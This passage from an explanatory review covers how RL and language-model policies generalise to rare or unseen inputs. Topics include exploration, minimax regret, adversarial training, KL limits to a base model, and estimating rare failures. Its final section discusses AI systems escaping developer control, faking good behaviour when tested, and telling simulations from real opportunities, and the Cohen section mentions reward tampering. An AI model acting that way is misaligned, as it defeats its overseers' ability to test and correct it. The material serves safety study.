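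Their main example is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take one opaque box or take both that box and a transparent one with a small prize. A predictor who knows the agent's policy has put a large prize in the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box. In their version, if $p$ is the probability that the agent takes one box, the expected rewards are

$$q(\text{one box})=10p,\qquad q(\text{both boxes})=10p+5.$$

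For any fixed policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. But a policy that takes one box with probability $p$ earns $5+5p$ on average, which is highest when the agent always takes one box.

Suppose an ε-greedy agent starts by taking one box and earning nearly 10. It occasionally explores by taking both boxes and earns about 15, because the predictor responds to the agent's usual policy and not to the random choice. The agent learns to prefer both boxes, the predictor stops filling the opaque box, and the agent's reward falls to about 5. Exploration has led the agent to a worse policy even though it gave accurate information about each action.

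Bell and colleagues prove that if the policy of a learner of this kind converges, the limit must be ratifiable, which means that every action the agent takes is optimal given that it has that policy. The proof assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate for whatever policy it settles on, and that it eventually takes only the actions with the highest estimates. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. Without endless exploration, the estimates need to be accurate only for actions the learner continues to take. It may then never learn that taking both boxes would pay more, so the theorem no longer rules out taking one box.

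When both players in a symmetric game use the same policy, that policy is ratifiable exactly when their using it is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the players get 2 each if both choose a, 1 each if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. If an agent chooses b except when it occasionally tries a at random, its opponent nearly always chooses b too, so trying a nearly always earns nothing. The agent therefore keeps choosing b, although a policy of always choosing a would earn twice as much.

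Some learners never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, an agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death predicts the agent's choice from its policy and goes to that city. The agent receives a reward of 10 for avoiding Death and 0 otherwise. Choosing each city half the time is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. An ε-greedy agent that explores forever cannot converge to it, because it always favours one city. It learns that the other city is safer, switches to favouring that one, and repeats the cycle. Bell and colleagues construct another problem in which even an agent that uses Boltzmann exploration, and can therefore mix its actions evenly, almost surely fails to converge if its temperature falls slowly.

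### Should good decisions need exploration?

In decision theory, exploration also lets an agent calculate $\mathbb{E}[U\mid a]$ for every action without dividing by zero, because acting at random some of the time gives each action a positive probability. Researchers disagree about whether this solves the problem of untaken actions or only avoids it.

In one proposed test environment that illustrates the difficulty, an agent reports how much utility it expects from each action. The environment usually carries out the action with the highest reported utility, but with a small probability it picks one at random. Before reporting, the agent receives an accurate description of its behaviour and an observation that may reveal whether the coming choice will be random. The test scores the agent on the utility it obtains and on how accurately it predicted the utility of the action taken.

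Suppose a prize lies to the left or to the right, and the observation reveals both its location and that the agent will not explore. If the agent ignores the observation, it can condition on either action but doesn't know where the prize is. If it uses the observation and learns that the prize is on the left, it knows that it will go left. The probability of going right is then zero, so conditioning on going right again gives 0/0.

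In a later version of the environment, the agent can solve the problem by using the observation to work out where the prize is, keeping that conclusion, and forgetting whether it will explore. It can then estimate the value of going right from cases where the prize was on the left and it went right at random. If exploration has probability ε and utilities lie between 0 and $U_{\max}$, an agent built on this idea obtains the highest possible expected utility in this family of problems. When it is not exploring, its forecast for the action taken is within $4U_{\max}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For ε = 0.0001, the error is at most 4% of $U_{\max}$ at least 99% of the time.

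The solution relies on exploration being independent of everything else that affects the outcome. It would fail in a version of the Troll Bridge problem where the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses because it is exploring. All the random crossings would then end badly, and the agent would conclude that crossing is dangerous. The same kind of false correlation arises for the agent that takes the $10 only when its circuits are damaged.

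Critics of exploration argue that an agent shouldn't have to make bad decisions occasionally in order to make good ones. Someone deciding whether to jump off a cliff doesn't need to jump now and then to know that it would be harmful. On this view, an agent that hasn't finished thinking is already uncertain about what it will do, and a better theory would use that uncertainty instead of adding noise. Exploration also fails if a predictor cannot tell when the agent will explore, as in Newcomb's problem.

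Defenders reply that nearly all algorithms for repeated choices explore, because otherwise an early underestimate of an action might never be corrected. Critics accept this when information from one round is useful in later ones, but object to exploring in a single decision merely to make a calculation possible. Some defenders answer that an agent needs a way to avoid being certain about its own actions, and that exploration is good enough while researchers work on the separate question of what would happen if the agent acted differently.

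Others suggest adding noise and letting it go to zero. The result can depend on how the noise disappears, although they doubt that it would. For example, the two versions of the assistant shared a prior but reached opposite conclusions about the date.

A comment on *Open problems regarding counterfactuals* notes that the problem with exploration already arises in ordinary reinforcement learning. It suggests that people often don't need risky experiments because the world is regular, so someone who favours simple explanations can predict the results of many actions they have never tried. It adds that this cannot be the whole answer, since people do sometimes need to experiment.

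## Can training be made to reach rare and unseen inputs?

For inputs that exploration cannot supply, developers can change how training scores a policy, change the inputs, keep the policy close to one they trust, or make it cautious when an input looks new. Each method covers only some of the inputs that ordinary training misses.

### Scoring a policy by its worst situation

Failures on rare inputs barely lower average reward, so a developer could instead maximise reward in the worst situation. But in some situations every policy does badly. Suppose a mouse earns 1 for finding cheese in a maze, and in some mazes a wall seals the cheese off. Every policy then has a worst-case reward of 0, so good and bad policies score the same on this objective.

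Regret avoids the problem by comparing a policy with the best policy for the same situation. If $\theta$ is a situation, such as one layout of the maze, and $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the policy's expected total reward there, its expected regret is

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

The minimax expected regret objective minimizes the largest regret, $\min_\pi\max_\theta G(\pi;\theta)$. Every policy has zero regret in a sealed maze, so such mazes no longer affect the choice of policy.

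*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares minimax regret with average reward. Suppose the cheese is in the top-left corner in all but one maze in 1,000, and a policy always sends the mouse to that corner. The policy loses only 0.001 of the average reward, but its regret is 1 in the mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. A training method that accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best average reward could therefore return this one. Requiring worst-case regret within 0.01 of the lowest possible would rule it out.

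Their two theorems generalise this. Call a level "distinguishing" if a policy that is optimal for an unintended goal can lose more than $C$ of the intended reward there. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their share in use, and let total rewards lie between 0 and 1. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward in training is optimal for the unintended goal in use, and its intended reward there is more than $\beta C$ below the best possible. By contrast, every policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax regret optimum is within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward in use, whatever the mix of levels.

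The second theorem is easy to prove if the policy can observe which level it is in. Some policy then acts optimally in every level and has no regret in any of them, so a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each level. If the policy cannot observe the level, some regret is unavoidable. For example, suppose the payment program receives only the amount on an invoice and pays with probability $p$. Its regret is $1-p$ on genuine invoices and $100p$ on forged ones. The larger of these is smallest at $p=1/101$, where both are about 0.99. The program would then hold 99% of invoices, whereas the policy with the best average reward pays them all.

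The first theorem shows only that misgeneralisation is possible, because it does not model a network's inductive bias. The second assumes that the developer can train on distinguishing levels and that the reward there is correct, but the developer doesn't need to know which unintended goal the policy might learn.

### Where regret-based training fell short

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both objectives in three grid worlds. In one, the cheese is usually in the corner, and in another it is usually on a dish. In the third, a mouse collects keys to open chests. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key is useful. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that values keys for their own sake wastes time collecting more than it needs.

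Training to maximise average reward used domain randomisation, which draws each level at random from a fixed distribution. Training to minimise the largest regret used algorithms that store levels on which the current policy has high estimated regret and train on those. The simpler algorithm, PLR, can only reuse levels drawn from the original distribution, while ACCEL also makes small random edits to stored levels.

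With domain randomisation, the mouse pursued the wrong goal in the corner and key games unless at least about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, 1% was enough to prevent this. The regret-based algorithms usually trained on distinguishing levels far more often than random sampling would, and in the corner game they all succeeded at 1%. With exact regret calculations, ACCEL succeeded in every game at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

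Calculating exact regret requires the best possible score on each level, which the researchers computed with a separate program for each game. A more practical estimate uses the highest score the agent has achieved on the level. In the key game, agents rarely did well on distinguishing levels by chance, so this estimate made the regret on those levels look small. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation.

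The algorithms also struggled when distinguishing levels were very rare, because they had few to find and reuse. When there were none, only versions whose edits could create such levels succeeded. The assistant would similarly need a program that can generate 2026 prompts and a grader that scores the replies correctly. Training would still not reach inputs that the program cannot generate or whose replies the grader misjudges.

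### Training on varied and adversarial inputs

Domain randomisation can also widen the support of the training distribution. If a developer randomises the year tag between 2000 and 2050, training can include prompts tagged "2026", and the assistant can earn rewards on them. Randomisation covers only the features someone thought to vary, and combinations of those features can still be rare.

In adversarial training, the developer searches for inputs on which the current policy fails and adds them to the training data. The search can find inputs that random sampling would almost never produce. But Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that training against one search method generally gives only weak protection against inputs found by another.

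Adversarial training can also make a policy's estimates less accurate. Many reinforcement learning agents, including Q-learners, choose actions by their value estimates $Q(s,a)$, which together make up a value function. Small changes to what such an agent observes can make it behave erratically, so researchers have added penalties that favour the same choice across all observations close to the real one. Korkmaz (2026), in *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, studies the side effects. One such penalty is

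$$\sum_s\;\max_{\hat s\text{ near }s}\Bigl[\max_{a\ne a^*}Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\Bigr],$$

where $a^*$ is the agent's preferred action in $s$. The penalty falls as the gap between the preferred action and its closest rival widens, even if the gap becomes larger than it really is.

The paper's *Supplementary Material* proves that for some environments, a value function that overestimates the best action and puts the others in the wrong order has a lower combined loss than the true values. In one case the proof covers, three actions have true values of 1, 0.5 and 0.45, but estimates of 1.1, 0.45 and 0.495 have a lower loss. An agent with these estimates still takes the best action, but if that action becomes unavailable, it chooses the worst of the three.

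Korkmaz found a similar effect in Atari games by making agents sometimes take the action they ranked second. In RoadRunner, this did little harm to an ordinary agent but greatly reduced the score of one trained with a robust method called RADIAL. Taking the action ranked last harmed the RADIAL agent less than the ordinary one, so the RADIAL agent was also worse at identifying the worst action. Two other robust methods also produced inaccurate action values.

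The proof concerns a small constructed environment, and these tests forced the agents to take actions they would normally avoid. The results suggest that making an agent resistant to small changes in its input can worsen its behaviour when its usual choice is unavailable, but they do not show that adversarial training makes its usual choices worse.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

A developer can limit how far reinforcement learning moves a policy from one that people trust, instead of trying to cover every input. For language models, the trusted policy is usually a base model trained to imitate human text. The usual penalty for departing from the base model covers only training prompts. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) considers a stronger limit that applies to all the agent's future actions, whatever it observes, and shows that even this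 can fail because the base model only approximates the people it imitates.

The limit is on the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\beta)$ between the new policy $\pi$ and the base policy $\beta$. This divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\beta)$ over the new policy's actions, as in the usual penalty.

Suppose a trusted person never deletes files without asking, but an imitator does so with probability 1%. The imitator still scores well on the usual measure of imitation, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{person}\|\text{imitator})$, which is only about 0.01. A policy that always deletes the files without asking has an infinite divergence from the person but a divergence of only $\log 100\approx4.6$ from the imitator, so a limit of 5 on divergence from the imitator would allow it.

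A Bayesian imitator has a good reason to give some probability to such actions. It weighs many hypotheses about how the person chooses, and in a new situation it does not know enough to rule all the bad ones out. Cohen and colleagues prove this with Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian reasoning in which every computable hypothesis has a prior probability of $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the length in bits of its program. Their argument runs as follows:

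1. Choose an event that has never happened in the training data, such as the first prompt tagged "2026".
2. For every hypothesis about the person, construct a twin that makes the same predictions until the event happens, and afterwards predicts actions that nearly maximise the agent's reward.
3. The twin's program needs some number $\Delta$ of extra bits to describe the event, the reward and the search for good actions. Its prior probability is therefore at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's.
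4. The event has never happened, so the data fit both hypotheses equally well and this ratio does not change.
5. When the event happens, the imitator must therefore give a real share of its probability to the reward-maximising behaviour. The agent can adopt that behaviour at a total cost of at most about $\Delta$ bits of divergence.

As with the archaic bird names, the prior determines behaviour that the data leave open. The penalty is low if the event and the reward are simple to describe, and it does not depend directly on the amount of training data. More data leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but this helps extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that, over time, the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

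The result is worrying only if nearly maximal reward is a sign of bad behaviour, for example because the agent has taken control of its own reward. Real language models are not Solomonoff inductors either, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. They trained it to play a teacher in a conversation, with a reward based on how positive the student's replies sounded. Each episode lasted 256 tokens, and they limited the total divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms).

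The teacher learned to say nothing, and the student tended to stay silent too, which earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence from the original model came in the first few replies. After several empty turns, the original model also assigned high probability to more of them, so continuing added almost no divergence. With the limit at 10 nats, the policy could switch to any behaviour that the original model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had just said, "I didn't want to bother you."

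Another language model compared transcripts and chose the original teacher over the 10-nat version in 84.7% of cases and over the 20-nat version in 88.7%. Empty replies were about as common in longer episodes as in shorter ones at 10 nats, and more common at 20 nats, although the limit per token was lower in the longer episodes. The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can switch an imitator to simple, unwanted behaviour for a small initial penalty. It does not test whether the policies that maximise reward are generally simple.

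One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person it imitates and assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. Suppose one hypothesis assigns 0.95 to asking before deleting and 0.05 to deleting at once, while another assigns 0.9 to asking and 0.1 to doing nothing. The pessimistic imitator then assigns 0.9 to asking and 0 to the other two actions, and it requests human help with the remaining probability of 0.1.

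If the imitator's set of candidate policies includes the person's true policy, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. It therefore gives zero probability to anything the person would never do. A policy that might do such a thing has infinite divergence from the imitator, so any finite limit on divergence rules it out. The set can be made large enough to include the true policy with any desired probability short of certainty, provided that policy was among the original hypotheses. Requests for help also become rarer over time, because the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum. They could still be frequent, since a probability of $1/\sqrt t$ at step $t$ meets this condition but produces about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

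Nobody yet has a practical way to build this imitator for a large model. It would also stop the agent from doing useful things that no person would do, and it needs someone to answer its requests.

### Asking for help when an input looks new

An agent can ask for help without imitating anyone, as long as it can recognise when it needs it. Plaut describes a test of this in CoinRun, the game in which an agent learned to run to the right-hand end instead of collecting the coin. The agent could hand control to an expert for the rest of the level, and the researchers measured how its score varied with how often it did so. Several standard methods of detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. Plaut's explanation is that moving the coin, a small yellow object, is a subtler change than those methods usually have to detect.

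Asking when the agent's most probable action had a low probability worked better. So did a rule that ignored the input and asked with a fixed probability at every step. An agent that has missed the coin stays in the level for longer, so this rule gives it more chances to ask. That works only because reaching the wrong place in CoinRun is harmless, and the request would come too late if the agent's mistake caused damage at once.

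The probability a language model assigns to its answer gives some indication of whether the answer is right. Plaut and colleagues tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. For models with only pretraining, this probability was close to the actual chance that the answer was right. After further training for chat, the probabilities no longer matched the accuracy, but correct answers still tended to have higher probabilities.

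In another experiment, a prompt told language-model agents to quit a task if they couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. Across 12 models and 144 tasks, average safety scores rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by 0.03. The experiment didn't include a prompt that mentioned safety but not quitting, so the option to quit may not have caused the improvement.

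Plaut's "Heaven or Hell" problem shows why guarantees for cautious agents require assumptions. An agent chooses once between two actions, one of which gives a reward of 1 forever and the other 0 forever. It can't learn which action is better by trying both, because it can't undo its choice.

Plaut and colleagues study an agent that asks a mentor what to do in unfamiliar states and follows a standard learning algorithm elsewhere. They prove that over $T$ steps, both the number of questions and the agent's total shortfall from the mentor's reward grow more slowly than $T$, so the average of each per step goes to zero as $T$ grows. This holds even if some mistakes are irreparable. The proof assumes local generalisation: what the agent learns in one state applies to similar states, less reliably as they become less similar. It also assumes that the agent can measure this similarity perfectly,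 and it places standard limits on how complicated the learning problem is.

A second theorem covers an agent without a mentor. At each step, the agent either follows its trained policy or abstains, which earns 0. The reward for following the policy is positive on fully familiar inputs and cannot change faster than a fixed rate as inputs become less familiar. For example, if the reward is 1 on familiar inputs and falls by at most 2 per unit of distance from them, following the policy earns at least 0 up to a distance of 0.5. At 0.6, the agent could lose at most 0.2, so it can try the policy there with little risk. By extending its range gradually, the agent approaches the reward of the best possible rule for when to act and when to abstain. The theorem also assumes that inputs arrive independently from a fixed distribution.

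The theorem assumes a limit on how fast the reward changes, which may not hold for a real network. Barzdukas and colleagues' model answered many questions tagged "2026" correctly and refused every question tagged "2027", although the prompts differed by a single digit. If the measure of distance treated these prompts as similar, the assumption would fail. Caution therefore does not cover inputs that look familiar but on which the policy behaves badly. Plaut also accepts that a misaligned agent could hide its uncertainty, and intends these methods as part of training for alignment, not as a way to catch such an agent.

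### Estimating failures too rare to observe

A developer who uses one of these methods still needs to check whether it worked. After $n$ random tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, because $(1-3/n)^n$ is about 5%. Lowering this bound to one in a billion would take about three billion tests without a failure.

Importance sampling can reduce the number of test inputs needed to estimate a rare failure rate. The tester draws inputs from a distribution $q$ that makes failures more common, then weights each failure by $p(x)/q(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the input's normal probability. Suppose the only input that causes a failure normally appears once in a million prompts, and $q$ produces it half the time. Each failure then counts as $10^{-6}/0.5=2\times10^{-6}$, and averaging over all samples gives the correct rate of one in a million.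 Choosing $q$ is difficult because the tester needs some idea of which inputs cause failures.

Wu and Hilton tested this on language models with one, two and four layers. For each distribution of random prompts, they asked how often a particular token would be the model's most probable output. The true probabilities, estimated from about four billion samples per distribution, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these outputs even once.

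Activation extrapolation estimates the probability of an output from the model's internal activity, without finding an input that causes it. One version splits the activity on each of $n$ prompts into two parts and recombines parts from different prompts, which gives $n^2$ artificial examples. This assumes that the two parts are independent. In one comparison, activation extrapolation and importance sampling both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling usually did best.

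Wu and Hilton are nevertheless interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling, like adversarial training, has to find failures. A developer could also train a model to lower the estimated probability of a failure. This amounts to adversarial training if the estimate comes from importance sampling, but it might reduce failures that no search can find if the estimate comes from activation extrapolation.

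In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest outputs as zero, while recombining activity tended to overestimate probabilities. Their method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, if an output's score passes each of nine thresholds 10% of the time, given that it passed the one before, the probability of passing all nine is $0.1^9$, or one in a billion. The method explores internal activity near each threshold using a fitted model of typical activity, so errors in that model affect the estimate.

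The best method depended on how heavily each kind of error was weighted. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, Parulekar and Liu's method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more, as they might in an audit for catastrophic failures, the method that tended to overestimate could do better. The experiments used tiny models and treated single tokens as failures.

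Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied more realistic models and harms. For each query, they measured the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour. Even when the model nearly always refuses a query, this probability can be above zero, and a harmful reply can then become likely over many queries. If 100,000 users each send a query with a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%.

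"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" found that as the number of queries $n$ grows, the highest probability that any one of them elicits the behaviour, $Q(n)$, tends to follow a power law in which $-\log Q(n)$ shrinks by the same factor for every tenfold increase in $n$. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of $e^{-8}$, or 0.03%, and the worst in 1,000 has $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%. Since $-\log Q(n)$ has halved from 8 to 4, the forecast is $e^{-2}$, or 14%, for the worst in 10,000 and $e^{-1}$, or 37%, for the worst in 100,000. The paper fits this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

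In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability that any one of 90,000 queries would elicit such information. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the test set sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as the queries the model receives in use, so it can forecast failures on rare inputs, but not on inputs that have zero probability under the test distribution.

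### Consistency on easy questions

Average accuracy can mislead on easy questions as well as on rare inputs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. For the main score, a model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly across repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). By this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%.

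All five models could pass every family of questions when allowed several attempts, so they had the necessary abilities but did not use them every time. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text. The figures overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers built each family from a question that at least one of five models had already got wrong.

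Small error rates matter more when an agent has to complete many steps. If each step succeeds 97% of the time and errors are independent, an agent is more likely than not to make a mistake within 23 steps. A mistake may also take the agent into a situation its training never covered.

### Inputs too dangerous to test

Some inputs cannot safely appear in either training or tests. In the essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could successfully act against its developers, for example by escaping their control. The developers could directly test whether an AI would reject such an opportunity only by giving it a real one. If the AI took it, they might not get a second chance. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

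A simulated opportunity to misbehave is safer than a real one, but it is a different input, and an AI that can tell the two apart may behave well only in the simulation. Minimax regret and adversarial training both require the developer to produce the situation and score what the agent does in it. Activation extrapolation requires a distribution that includes the dangerous inputs, though not an example of the failure.

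Other inputs would be safe to test but are unavailable. Carlsmith's examples include a world in which someone has cured cancer, and the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number published as a code-breaking challenge. A policy could check proposed factors by multiplying them, and behave differently whenever a prompt contained the right ones. Developers who did not know the factors could not write that prompt. Tasks that take months or need very expensive equipment are also hard to include in training more than a few times.

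As AI systems become more capable, fewer inputs are safe to give them. Developers can safely read an AI's messages if it cannot manipulate people, and can safely run it on an ordinary computer network if it cannot break out. An AI with enough skill at persuasion or hacking could use either situation to do real harm, so developers may be unable to study these new abilities before being exposed to them.

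Carlsmith does not think this makes the problem hopeless. People can be confident that a close friend would not kill them, even if the friend has never had the chance. An AI also needs to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on every possible one. Carlsmith suggests first getting an AI to follow instructions on safe inputs and making sure that it isn't faking good behaviour. Researchers could then study how its behaviour changes when it moves from one set of safe inputs to another, choosing moves that resemble the one from safe to dangerous inputs. They could also try to understand its internal reasoning, which might show how it would respond to a dangerous input without their having to test it on one.
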